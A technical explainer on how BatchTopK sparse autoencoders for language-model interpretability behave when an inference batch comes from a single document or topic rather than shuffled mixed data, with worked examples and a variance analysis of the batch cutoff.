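# How sparse autoencoders behave when an inference batch comes from one document or topic

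## How a sparse autoencoder chooses active features, and why training batches are shuffled

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to interpret a larger one, usually a language model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Individual numbers in the vector are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction matches something a person can name, such as legal language or the names of cities. Each unit of the dictionary is called a feature, or a latent in many papers. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used this method in *Towards Monosemanticity*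 to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model, and other groups have since applied it to models with billions of parameters.

Only a few features should be active on any one token, so every sparse autoencoder needs a rule for choosing them. Most rules choose features for each token separately. BatchTopK, introduced in 2024, sets one limit on active features for a whole batch of tokens, so the features chosen for a token depend partly on the other tokens in the batch. Training batches are random mixtures of many documents, but a batch at inference may come from one contract, one prompt template or a set of articles about one topic. No published experiment appears to measure directly how this difference affects a language-model autoencoder, so most conclusions about it follow from the definitions of the rules or from related cases.

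### From activation vector to reconstruction

Write x for the activation vector of one token. The encoder is a matrix W with a bias vector b, and it computes one score for each feature:

z = Wx + b

The entries of z are the pre-activations. A sparsity rule S sets most of them to zero and leaves the others unchanged:

f = S(z)

A feature is active on the token if its entry in f is above zero. The number of active features is the token's L0, a name that papers also use for the average of this number over many tokens. The decoder, a second matrix D with a bias vector c, then rebuilds the activation vector:

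x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds these directions together, weighted by the entries of f. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂, and training adjusts W, b, D and c to make it small over hundreds of millions of tokens or more. Even when the error is small, x̂ could still lack something important, so researchers usually also replace x with x̂ in the language model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

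Early sparse autoencoders chose active features with the ReLU function, which only sets negative scores to zero. To encourage sparsity, the training loss added a penalty proportional to the sum of the active scores. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes a side effect called shrinkage, in which the penalty pushes down every score, including those needed for accurate reconstruction. In the paper's one-feature example, the correct score is 1 and the penalty has weight 1, so training minimises (1 − f)² + f, where f is the feature's score. The minimum is at f = 1/2. The newer rules largely avoid shrinkage because they separate choosing the active features from estimating their strength.

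### TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations of each token:

TopK(z)ᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is one of the k largest entries of z, and 0 otherwise

Every token then has the same L0, which the researcher picks in advance. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 autoencoders of this type on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They point out that a feature can be inactive on a token simply because k other features scored higher.

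JumpReLU compares each pre-activation with a threshold:

JumpReLU(z)ᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used this rule for a large public collection of autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models, with a separate learned threshold θᵢ for each feature. L0 can differ from token to token, and whether a feature is active does not depend on the other features' scores. However, researchers cannot set the average L0 directly. It depends on a penalty in the training loss, and reaching a target can take several training runs. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained autoencoders of all three types on Llama-3.1 8B. They could fix TopK at 32 active features per token and BatchTopK at 32 on average, while JumpReLU settled at about 100.

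Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted both the adjustable L0 of JumpReLU and the direct control of TopK. Take a batch of n tokens and write their pre-activations into one table Z, with a row for each token and a column for each feature. Then

BatchTopK(Z)ᵢⱼ = Zᵢⱼ if Zᵢⱼ is one of the n × k largest entries of the whole table, and 0 otherwise

The activation budget is n × k. It fixes the average L0 of the batch at k, but a single token may have more or fewer than k active features. The batch cutoff is the smallest pre-activation that BatchTopK keeps. Within one batch, BatchTopK gives the same result as JumpReLU with every threshold set just below the batch cutoff. The two rules differ only because the batch cutoff changes from one batch to the next.

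The table compares the rules on an invented batch of three tokens. It lists each token's four largest pre-activations and those each rule keeps, with k = 2 for TopK and BatchTopK and a threshold of 1.0 for JumpReLU.

| Token | Pre-activations | TopK | JumpReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.2, 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 3.0, 2.4, 1.9, 1.1 | 3.0, 2.4 | 3.0, 2.4, 1.9, 1.1 | 3.0, 2.4, 1.9 |
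| C | 2.0, 1.5, 0.6, 0.3 | 2.0, 1.5 | 2.0, 1.5 | 2.0, 1.5 |
| Total active | | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Where TopK would activate a feature on token A with a score of only 0.4, BatchTopK activates token B's third feature instead. If token A is replaced by a token with scores of 2.8, 2.2, 1.6 and 0.5, the six largest scores in the batch become 3.0, 2.8, 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.9, and the batch cutoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9. Token C then loses its second feature, although its own scores are unchanged. Under TopK or JumpReLU, token C would have the same two features in both batches. BatchTopK is therefore a batch-coupled sparsity rule, meaning that a token's active features depend on the other tokens in the batch.

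### Why the number of features should vary

The argument for a shared budget is that some tokens need more features than others. To check that their autoencoder used this flexibility, Bussmann and colleagues plotted the number of active features per token, which ranged from one to more than 80. Start-of-text tokens form a separate peak at the low end of the distribution. A start-of-text token marks the beginning of a sequence, so the model has processed no other tokens at that point and the activation vector carries little information. TopK would still activate k features there.

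The start-of-text token can explain only a little of the benefit. Bussmann and colleagues cut their text into sequences of at most 128 tokens and trained on batches of 4,096 tokens, so each batch should contain about 32 start-of-text tokens. With k = 32, a batch allows 131,072 activations in total. If each start-of-text token uses one feature where TopK would have used 32, that frees 992 activations, less than 1 percent of the total. Any substantial gain must come from differences among ordinary tokens. Many autoencoders are trained without the start-of-text token anyway, since both Lieberum and colleagues and He and colleagues leave it out of their data.

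The size of the gain seems to depend on the setting. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and on Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average L0, and that its reconstructions did less damage to the model's predictions. BatchTopK also beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 Small, but on Gemma 2 2B it did less damage to predictions than JumpReLU only at k = 16, the sparsest setting they tried. Newer figures from Koriagin and colleagues show no advantage over TopK. With an average of 32 active features per token, TopK captured 68.07 percent of the variance in the activations and BatchTopK captured 68.03 percent. This result covers one layer of one model with one dictionary size, and the experiment was not meant to rank the rules, so it does not overturn the earlier finding, but it suggests that the case for BatchTopK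 is weaker on some models than on others.

### The shuffled activation buffer

A language model reads text in order, so it produces activation vectors one document at a time. Feeding them to the autoencoder in that order would produce batches with little variety, because activation vectors from different positions in the same document tend to be highly correlated, as He and colleagues note, citing earlier work at Anthropic. For example, a document about tax law will keep activating the features for law and money, so a training step on that document alone would adjust those features many times and most of the dictionary hardly at all.

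The usual remedy is an activation buffer. In the version He and colleagues describe, the language model reads documents cut to 1,024 tokens each, and its activation vectors fill the buffer. The autoencoder then trains on vectors drawn from the buffer in random order. Once training has used half of the buffer, the program refills it with vectors from new documents and shuffles the whole buffer again. Storing all activations in advance and shuffling them once would mix them better, but each activation vector of this model takes up about 4,000 times as much space as its token.

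Buffers of about a million tokens are common. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used one of that size, and Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their stored activations in buckets of about a million. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) also used a buffer of 1,000,000 tokens and said they mixed documents to avoid training instability.

A buffer of a million tokens holds nearly a thousand sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a random batch of 4,096 tokens, the size that several of these groups use, takes about four tokens from each sequence. Without shuffling, four consecutive sequences would fill the same batch. The shuffled batch is a mixed batch, one whose tokens come at random from many unrelated documents, and the autoencoder trains on practically no other kind. Under BatchTopK, each token therefore shares its budget with tokens from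 hundreds of other texts during training.

### Evidence on whether shuffling matters

There is surprisingly little evidence about shuffling, given how widespread it is. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that a perfect shuffle would improve little on their buckets of a million, but had not checked this systematically. The existing experiments test whether shuffling helps an autoencoder learn, and their results differ.

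Conmy (2023), in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, trained autoencoders on a one-layer model without shuffling the buffer of 2¹⁹ tokens (about half a million). Conmy expected much worse results, but the three unshuffled autoencoders matched or beat the best shuffled ones on the trade-off between L0 and the quality of the language model's predictions. Conmy did not recommend giving up shuffling. The post was a quick write-up, many of the runs had stopped early, and a result on another model was ambiguous. The documents also still arrived in random order.

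A few months later Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Conmy, reported the opposite in a footnote. They found that shuffling the buffer was important on Pythia-2.8B, a larger open model, with sequences of 2,048 tokens. They contrast this with the earlier finding, which came from sequences of 128 tokens, but give no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Sequence length may explain much of the disagreement. Both projects trained on batches of 4,096 tokens. Without shuffling, a batch of that size holds about 32 sequences of 128 tokens, which still gives it a fair amount of variety, but only two sequences of 2,048 tokens, which leaves almost none. The models also differ, and a deeper model probably carries more information about the whole text at every token, which would make the tokens of one document more alike. Nobody has varied sequence length and model separately, so this remains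 an inference.

The most direct test of concentrated batches is in Karvonen (2025), *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*. Karvonen took autoencoders already trained in the ordinary way on shuffled activations and briefly fine-tuned them with an objective that also rewards reconstructions for preserving the language model's predictions. The model needs intact sequences to compute those predictions, so individual tokens could not be shuffled. Karvonen compared batches of 2 and 32 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, over 25 million tokens of fine-tuning. Scores on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful an autoencoder's features are, differed only slightly.

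This is mild evidence that autoencoders which have already learned their features from mixed batches do not suffer much from a short period of training on text from two sequences at a time. But both arms of the comparison used unshuffled text, so it does not show what effect shuffling would have had. In another part of the same work, autoencoders trained on the prediction objective from the start scored lower on several SAEBench tests. Karvonen suspected correlated batches there too, and suggested that much larger batches might help. That suspicion is untested, and both sets of autoencoders had seen the same text in the same unshuffled order, so correlation could explain the gap only if the prediction objective is more sensitive to it.

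Karvonen's batch-size test used TopK, so its result doesn't apply when tokens share a budget. Under TopK, a token's active features depend on that token and the current weights, so the rest of the batch can affect them only gradually, through training updates to the weights. Under BatchTopK, the rest of the batch also affects them immediately through the batch cutoff, even when the weights are fixed. The two earlier findings don't apply to a shared budget either, because neither the ReLU autoencoders nor the gated ones that Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed have one.

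Koriagin and colleagues worked mainly with BatchTopK, but they studied the related question of how many different activation vectors an autoencoder needs if it can train on the same ones repeatedly. For a dictionary of about 32,000 features and a training run of 640 million tokens, 40 million different vectors were enough to come within half a percentage point of the best result under all three selection rules. They also trained BatchTopK autoencoders on mathematical text alone and on Python code alone, and evaluated each on held-out text of the same kind. The experiment therefore did not test an autoencoder trained on general text with a batch from a single domain.

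### From training batches to a user's batches

At inference, there is usually no shuffled buffer, and the batch is the prompt, document or collection under study. Bussmann and colleagues recognise that BatchTopK makes the tokens in a batch depend on one another, and for inference they replace it with a fixed threshold that they estimate from many batches.

The 2024 paper that introduced BatchTopK had already given a more specific reason not to use the batch rule at inference. It said that the autoencoder trains on activations from many different sequences, while the features in an inference batch, or in a single sequence, will be correlated with one another. The paper did not test this by running the same autoencoder on a mixed batch and on a batch from one document and comparing the resulting features.

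## What counts as a homogeneous batch

A batch is homogeneous if all its tokens come from the same document, prompt template or topic. A batch can be homogeneous under one of these groupings but not another, so the term is exact only when the grouping is stated. For example, a hundred news reports about one election form a batch that is homogeneous by topic but not by document. Many real batches, such as an unshuffled one with text from four documents, fall between homogeneous and mixed.

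### Context, batch composition and unfamiliar data

A token's context is the earlier text that the language model used to compute its activation vector. The word "consideration" gets a different vector in a contract than in a thank-you letter because the preceding words differ. The batch composition is the set of tokens whose vectors the autoencoder receives at the same time. The language model has already computed these vectors, so moving a token to another batch leaves its activation vector x and its pre-activations Wx + b unchanged. Under BatchTopK, only the batch cutoff can change.

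A researcher could isolate the effect of batch composition by storing the language model's vectors for one long contract and running the autoencoder on them twice, once all together and once mixed into batches with vectors from hundreds of other texts. Any difference in the active features would then come from the batch. Running the language model on each sentence of the contract separately would be a different experiment, because it would change the vectors.

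"Shuffling" can refer to two different operations. An activation buffer shuffles vectors after the language model has computed them, so it changes only which vectors are batched together. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) shuffled the tokens of a prompt before the model processed it. This changed every token's context, and the resulting vectors were arranged differently.

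An autoencoder may do badly on a text because it saw little text of that kind in training, whether or not the batch is homogeneous. Lieberum and colleagues tested their autoencoders on different parts of the Pile, a text collection with 22 sources. Replacing activation vectors with reconstructions harmed the language model's predictions least on a set of mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection. They suggest that the mathematics is easy because it is formulaic, and that Europarl is hard because the training text was mostly English. Batch composition cannot explain this difference, because these autoencoders use JumpReLU, which treats each token separately. With BatchTopK, a poor result on a batch of Europarl text could come from the unfamiliar languages, the batch composition or both.

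Familiarity and homogeneity can occur in any combination, as these examples for an autoencoder trained on English web text show.

| | Mixed batch | Homogeneous batch |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | Tokens from hundreds of English web pages | One English news article |
| Unfamiliar data | Tokens from hundreds of web pages in other languages | One speech in Finnish |

### Hard cases

A book that changes subject is one document with several topics. A batch of 4,096 consecutive tokens covers roughly 3,000 English words, so a book of 100,000 words fills more than thirty batches, and most will each fall within a single chapter. Those batches are homogeneous by document and usually by topic, whereas a batch of tokens drawn at random from the whole book is homogeneous only by document. The difference probably matters, because some features follow the current subject. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*,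 Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) joined exam questions from different subjects into single sequences. They used an autoencoder they designed, which carries each feature's activity forward from token to token. A simple classifier using a small group of its most persistent features could identify the subject at each token almost as well as one using features chosen with the help of subject labels.

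A batch can also be homogeneous by topic when its tokens come from many documents. The language model reads each document separately, so tokens from different documents share no context. Shuffling a thousand articles on tax law through an activation buffer produces batches that mix many documents, as in training, but every token still comes from a text about tax law.

Prompts made by filling in one template can produce duplicate vectors. In the usual kind of language model, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the fixed words before the first blank have the same vectors in every prompt, apart from rounding. With 100 prompts and a fixed opening of 20 tokens, the batch contains 2,000 vectors from the opening but only 20 distinct ones. Fixed words after the first blank have different vectors in each prompt because the text before them differs.

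Chat models add a template whose prefix marks the start of the user's message. When Lieberum and colleagues trained some autoencoders on a chat model, they left out these prefix tokens, which are the same for every document and have much larger activation vectors than ordinary tokens. Pre-activations tend to grow with the size of the vector, so if a batch includes such tokens, they might take up a disproportionate share of the activations that BatchTopK keeps. This is an inference from the definition of BatchTopK.

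The definition also works for images. Many vision models cut an image into square patches and process them as tokens, so the image takes the place of the document. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and about 21 such images would fill a batch of 4,096 tokens. If a user analyses one image at a time, the batch is homogeneous and much smaller. Patches usually share more context than words do, since each patch's vector can depend on every other patch, not just earlier ones.

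A batch of one token is homogeneous under every grouping, but it has no other tokens to affect the result. The budget n × k becomes k, so BatchTopK reduces to TopK. This can happen when a program runs the autoencoder on each token as the language model generates it. This differs from training, because a token that would have 10 or 60 active features in a mixed batch now has exactly k. A batch of n copies of one vector gives the same result, since its n × k largest scores are n copies of that vector's k largest.

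### Intraclass correlation

Calling a batch homogeneous does not say how alike its tokens are. Intraclass correlation measures this for one quantity at a time. It is the share of the quantity's variance that lies between groups:

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

Here V_between is the variance of the group averages and V_within is the average variance inside the groups. An ICC of 0 means all groups have the same average, and an ICC of 1 means every member of a group has the same value. The ICC is also the correlation between two members picked at random from the same group.

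For BatchTopK, a useful quantity is the number of strong pre-activations on a token, meaning those above the fixed threshold. Suppose four tokens of a contract have 20, 26, 28 and 34 strong pre-activations, and four tokens of a short story have 30, 36, 38 and 44. The averages are 27 and 37, each 5 away from the overall average of 32, so V_between is 25. The variance within each document is also 25, so the ICC is 25/(25 + 25), or 0.5.

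If the same eight numbers are divided differently, with 20, 26, 38 and 44 in the contract and 28, 30, 34 and 36 in the story, both documents average 32. The ICC is then 0, although the overall variation among tokens is unchanged. If k is 32, a batch from either document now needs exactly its budget, whereas in the first version the contract needs less and the story needs more. Even a small ICC can matter in a large batch, because differences between individual tokens average out over thousands of tokens while a difference between documents does not.

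A real estimate needs many documents and many tokens from each. With only four tokens per document, chance alone would make the documents' averages differ, so the formula as written would overstate the ICC. The ICC also applies only to the quantity measured. For example, the strength of a "tax law" feature could have a high ICC while the number of strong pre-activations has an ICC near zero.

### How alike the tokens of one document are

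Several studies have measured whether tokens in a document resemble one another, but none reports an ICC for the number of strong pre-activations. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) examined activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on text from the Pile. They asked whether tokens are independent and need about the same number of features wherever they occur in a text, which they say sparse autoencoders assume.

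Their first measure was autocorrelation, here the cosine similarity between a token's vector and the vectors 5 to 20 tokens earlier. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity at a given distance changed with the token's position in the text, so a document's statistics change from beginning to end. For comparison, they replaced the similarities at each distance with the average for that distance. This removes the effect of position but not the effect of sharing a document, so the comparison doesn't show how much more alike two tokens are when they come from the same document.

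That baseline can differ greatly between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between the last tokens of different prompts was about 0.2 in a Llama model and a Mistral model but about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A similarity of 0.8 within one document would therefore be strong evidence of resemblance in the Llama model but almost none in the Pythia model.

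Lubana and colleagues also measured how much of a token's vector can be built from the vectors before it. They projected each vector onto the space spanned by its context and found that 500 earlier tokens explained up to 80 percent of the variance. Earlier tokens would explain some of the variance even if they came from an unrelated document. Vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a random 500-dimensional space would capture about 22 percent of the variance of vectors pointing in random directions. Tokens from an unrelated document would probably capture more, because activation vectors are not spread evenly over all directions. The 80 percent figure is still evidence that a token's vector depends strongly on its context, but it isn't the share of the vector that is specific to its document.

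Their third result concerns intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of vectors varies. They took vectors at the same position t in many different texts, scaled them to length 1, and computed

d(t) = 1 / (average of cos² over all pairs of texts)

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. If the vectors spread evenly over m directions at right angles, d is m. The dimension rose steadily with position, so vectors from different texts become less alike as context accumulates. Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that later tokens need more features. But the formula cannot distinguish more features per token from more variety between texts. If each text used just one of 100 directions, and all 100 were equally common, d would be 100 although every token needed only one feature.

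Viswanathan and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension inside single texts, which is closer to the comparison needed here. They used four language models and 2,244 Pile texts of 1,024 tokens each, and estimated the dimension from each token vector's distances to its nearest neighbours. The tokens of one text typically had a dimension of around 10. They contrast this with values of around 40 for sets made of the last token of many different texts. Shuffling the words in the input raised the dimension, which suggests that coherent meaning, and not just a limited vocabulary, keeps it low. Both numbers are rough because they depend on the estimation method and the number of neighbours used, but the dimension is lower within a single text, as expected.

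Luo and colleagues studied individual features rather than whole vectors. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders and the related Matryoshka type on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They compared natural Pile documents with control text made by splicing together sentences from different documents, so that no two neighbouring sentences had the same source. Both kinds of text have coherent sentences, but only the natural documents stay on the same subject.

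For each feature, they measured the activation vector's projection onto the feature's direction and tracked it after a token on which the feature was active. Their persistence score is 1 if the projection's full rise above its average remains τ tokens later, and 0 if the projection has returned to its average. The median score was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens in natural documents, but fell to about zero much earlier in spliced text. The decline roughly followed a power law, τ^(−β), with β about 0.32 for natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for spliced text. At those rates, about 26 percent of the score at one token remains after 64 tokens in a natural document, compared with 2 to 3 percent in spliced text.

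A second experiment tested whether past feature activations help to reconstruct later vectors. In natural documents, the BatchTopK activations from one token earlier removed 0.89 percent of the remaining reconstruction error on Pythia-160M and about 0.40 percent on Gemma-2-2B. Activations from spliced text gave no improvement. The gains are small, but they exclude anything that persists in the text and that the autoencoder already reconstructs correctly.

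This is the best available evidence that a shared document affects individual features over long distances. However, it is evidence about context, because the language model read the spliced text as one sequence. The control therefore changed the activation vectors instead of comparing the same vectors in different batches.

### Why similar vectors do not determine the cutoff

BatchTopK ranks pre-activations regardless of which feature they belong to. Ignoring ties, the batch cutoff is the highest value for which tokens in the batch average at least k pre-activations at or above that value. A batch from one document therefore has a cutoff above the fixed threshold if its tokens average more than k pre-activations above that threshold, and a lower cutoff if they average fewer.

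A batch of similar tokens can have the same cutoff as a mixed batch. Suppose k = 2, every token of a recipe scores 3.0 and 2.0 on two cooking features, and every token of a contract scores 3.0 and 2.0 on two legal features, with all other scores below 1. The two documents share no active features, but the batch cutoff is 2.0 for the recipe alone, the contract alone and any mixture of them. A fixed threshold of 1.9 would keep the same features in each case.

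The tokens in a batch don't have to be similar for the cutoff to rise. In a hypothetical dense encyclopedia entry, every token scores 3.0, 2.5 and 2.2 on three features that no other token uses, so the tokens share only the number and size of their scores. If they make up the whole batch, a budget of two features per token raises the cutoff to 2.5, and every token loses its 2.2 feature, which the fixed threshold would keep.

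Tokens can also have similar activation vectors but different active features. Lubana and colleagues generated 50 short stories with clear breaks between events and compared the feature activations of pairs of tokens, after subtracting the average. For ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, the similarity was generally low even when both tokens came from the same event. In another set of stories, these autoencoders mainly grouped tokens of the same word together. This is compatible with the persistence that Luo and colleagues found, because a vector can keep pointing partly along a feature's direction even when the feature's score is too low for it to be selected.

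None of these studies reports the ICC of the number of strong pre-activations, with documents, templates or topics as the groups. Calculating it requires only a fixed threshold and a count for each token. Position in the text would need to be analyzed separately. If later tokens do have more strong pre-activations, as Lubana and colleagues suspect, a batch from the middle of a long document could have a higher cutoff than a mixed batch even if all documents had the same average.

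## How the shared budget is redistributed

BatchTopK shifts its budget from tokens with few strong pre-activations to tokens with many. In a mixed batch, the budget can move between documents, but in a single-document batch it can move only between that document's tokens. A document with many strong pre-activations therefore gets fewer active features in a single-document batch than in a mixed one, and a document with few strong pre-activations gets more. These effects follow from the definition of BatchTopK, but their size on real text depends on how much documents differ, which nobody appears to have measured for a language-model autoencoder.

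### The cutoff for a single document

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines BatchTopK as choosing exactly n × k pre-activations from a batch of n tokens so that their sum is as large as possible. The best choice takes every pre-activation at or above some level, the batch cutoff, and none below it, since replacing a higher value with a lower one would reduce the sum. For one token, let N(t) be the number of pre-activations above t, which falls or stays the same as t rises. Ignoring ties, the cutoff is the value of t at which the average of N(t) over the batch reaches k.

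Now let θ be the fixed threshold, here a single number shared by all features, and let E stand for the average over all tokens in the data. For θ to give the same average L0 as BatchTopK, it must satisfy

E[N(θ)] = k

A large mixed batch resembles the data as a whole, so its cutoff is close to θ. Luo and colleagues describe the thresholded rule they use after training as an equivalent form of BatchTopK, and the two do nearly agree for large mixed batches.

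For a large batch from one document D, the average runs over the tokens of D alone, and the cutoff is the value of t that solves

E[N(t) | D] = k

The solution is above θ for a dense document, meaning one that averages more than k pre-activations above θ, and below θ for a sparse one. The fixed threshold would have given the document an average L0 of E[N(θ) | D], whereas BatchTopK gives it k, so

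mean change per token = k − E[N(θ) | D]

With k = 64, a hypothetical document that would use 90 features per token under the fixed threshold loses 26 of them, or 29 percent, while one that would use 40 gains 24, or 60 percent. Because N(θ) averages k over the whole data set, running a large collection through BatchTopK one document at a time produces about as many activations in total as the fixed threshold does, but moves some of them from dense documents to sparse ones.

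The same cutoff applies to every token in a batch, so all the changes go in the same direction. A cutoff above θ removes features from some tokens and adds none, while a cutoff below θ adds features to some tokens and removes none.

When the batch rule is in use, average L0 gives no information about a document. A researcher who runs a contract and a recipe separately will count an average of 64 active features per token in both. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies BatchTopK to a model that designs molecules, and its software tests check that the average L0 of a batch equals k. Such a test confirms that the code follows the rule, but it would pass on a homogeneous batch as easily as on a mixed one.

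The fixed total also fixes the average rate at which features fire. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an autoencoder with 20,480 features and k = 64, so the average feature is active on 64/20,480, or about 0.3 percent, of the tokens in any batch. If a document's subject makes some features fire much more often than usual, the others must fire less often on average. Levinson avoided the batch rule when counting how often pairs of features fire together, because under that rule a feature's activity on a token depended on the rest of the batch.

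### How far the cutoff moves

Two documents can lose the same number of features while their cutoffs rise by different amounts. Suppose a contract and a poem both average 90 pre-activations above θ per token, and both must lose 26. In the contract, the density of scores just above θ is 260 per token for each unit of score, so raising the cutoff by 0.1 removes 26 of them. In the poem the density is only 65, so the cutoff has to rise by 0.4, and BatchTopK removes some features that were well above θ. In both documents, the weakest features are removed first. Similarly, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that features close to the cutoff were the most likely to drop out when a text was paraphrased.

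For a given autoencoder and batch, raising k either lowers the cutoff or leaves it unchanged. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that among BatchTopK autoencoders trained separately with different budgets, those with a higher L0 also had lower thresholds. Among JumpReLU autoencoders, however, thresholds rose with L0. Training changes the scores as well as the thresholds, so a cutoff of 2 in one autoencoder may be less strict than a cutoff of 1 in another. Measuring the effect of a homogeneous batch therefore requires comparing cutoffs within the same autoencoder.

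### Three batches of three tokens

An invented example shows how the budget is redistributed. With k = 2, a batch of three tokens has a budget of six activations. Token T has pre-activations of 5, 3, 2 and 0.5. The table shows T in a mixed batch and in a batch from a dense document whose tokens all resemble T. It also shows a batch from a sparse document.

| Batch | Pre-activations | Batch cutoff | Activations kept |
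|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | T: 5, 3, 2, 0.5 | 1.5 | 5, 3, 2 |
| | 6, 1, 0.4 | | 6 |
| | 4, 1.5, 0.3 | | 4, 1.5 |
| Dense document | T: 5, 3, 2, 0.5 | 3 | 5, 3 |
| | 5.2, 3.4, 2.6 | | 5.2, 3.4 |
| | 4.8, 3.1, 2.4 | | 4.8, 3.1 |
| Sparse document | 4, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.5 | 4, 0.6 |
| | 4.1, 0.5, 0.1 | | 4.1, 0.5 |
| | 3.9, 0.7, 0.3 | | 3.9, 0.7 |

In the mixed batch, T keeps three features because one of its neighbours has only one strong score. In the dense document, every token has three strong scores, so neither neighbour leaves any of the budget for T, and T loses the feature with a score of 2. The other two tokens lose features with scores of 2.6 and 2.4, although the mixed batch kept a feature with a score of 1.5. In the sparse document, every token has one strong score, and BatchTopK fills the remaining half of the budget with scores of 0.5 to 0.7.

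When the six tokens share a single batch, BatchTopK has a budget of 12 activations and a cutoff of 2. It keeps three features on every token of the dense document and one on every token of the sparse document, for totals of nine and three. A fixed threshold of 1.4 would make the same choices. Separating the documents into two batches moves three activations from the dense document to the sparse one without changing the total.

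The exchange increases total reconstruction error, at least in a simple case. If the feature directions all have length 1 and are at right angles, and each pre-activation is the correct strength for its feature, leaving out a feature adds the square of its score to the error. The dense document's error rises by 2² + 2.6² + 2.4², or 16.52, while the sparse document's falls by only 0.6² + 0.5² + 0.7², or 1.10. Under these assumptions, total error rises for any collection that loses as many features as it gains, because every lost score is above θ and every gained score is below it. Real feature directions overlap, so the changes in error would differ in practice, and some of the lost features might duplicate others.

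### Differences between tokens survive

A single cutoff for the document still allows some of its tokens to have more active features than others. If raising the cutoff removes the same proportion of features from every token, BatchTopK multiplies each token's count by k / E[N(θ) | D]. The next table applies this scaling to the documents averaging 90 and 40 features, each split equally between two kinds of token.

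| Document | Kind of token | Features under the fixed threshold | Features when the document fills the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, average 90 | Complex | 120 | 85 |
| | Simple | 60 | 43 |
| Sparse, average 40 | Complex | 60 | 96 |
| | Simple | 20 | 32 |

Complex tokens still have twice as many features as simple ones in the dense document and three times as many in the sparse one. But comparisons between the documents become misleading. Two tokens that would both have 60 features under the fixed threshold end up with 43 in the dense document and 96 in the sparse one. The second token would seem more than twice as complex, even though the batches caused the whole difference. Real tokens' feature counts would not all shrink or grow in proportion, but the average in any large batch from one document has to be 64.

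A batch with only a few documents falls in between, and what happens to one document depends on the others. Suppose three quarters of the tokens come from the dense document and one quarter from the sparse one. Under the fixed threshold, they would average 77.5 features per token, so BatchTopK multiplies the counts by 64/77.5, or about 0.83. The dense document falls from 90 features per token to 74, and the sparse one falls from 40 to 33, whereas it would have risen to 64 in a batch of its own.

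### Why larger batches hardly help

A larger batch reliably brings the cutoff close to θ only if its tokens are independent. When the tokens come from one document, the intraclass correlation determines how much closer a larger batch can bring the cutoff.

Suppose someone picks a document at random and fills a batch with n of its tokens. Let σ² be the variance of N(θ) across tokens in general, and let ρ be its intraclass correlation, which is also the correlation between the counts of two tokens from the same document. The variance of the sum of the counts is nσ² plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different tokens. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the batch average:

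Var(mean N) = (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The formula is standard for surveys that sample whole households or schools, where people in the same group tend to give similar answers. When ρ is 0, the variance falls as 1/n. When ρ is above 0, the variance approaches ρσ² rather than 0 as the batch grows.

The table gives the standard deviation of the batch average, in features per token, for σ = 20. The values of σ and the correlations are invented.

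| Intraclass correlation ρ | 256 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 2.36 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.43 | 6.33 | 6.32 |

For a batch of 4,096 tokens, a correlation of 0.1 between tokens raises the standard deviation of the batch average from 0.31 to 6.3 features per token. The batch average is then about as variable as the average of ten independent tokens. Making the batch sixteen times larger reduces the standard deviation by only about 0.01.

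If k is 64 and the standard deviation is 6.3, a typical document would gain or lose about six features per token, roughly a tenth of the budget. A document averaging 90 features per token, as in the earlier examples, would be about four standard deviations above the mean and so very rare. Changes as large as 26 features would be common only if documents differed much more than this.

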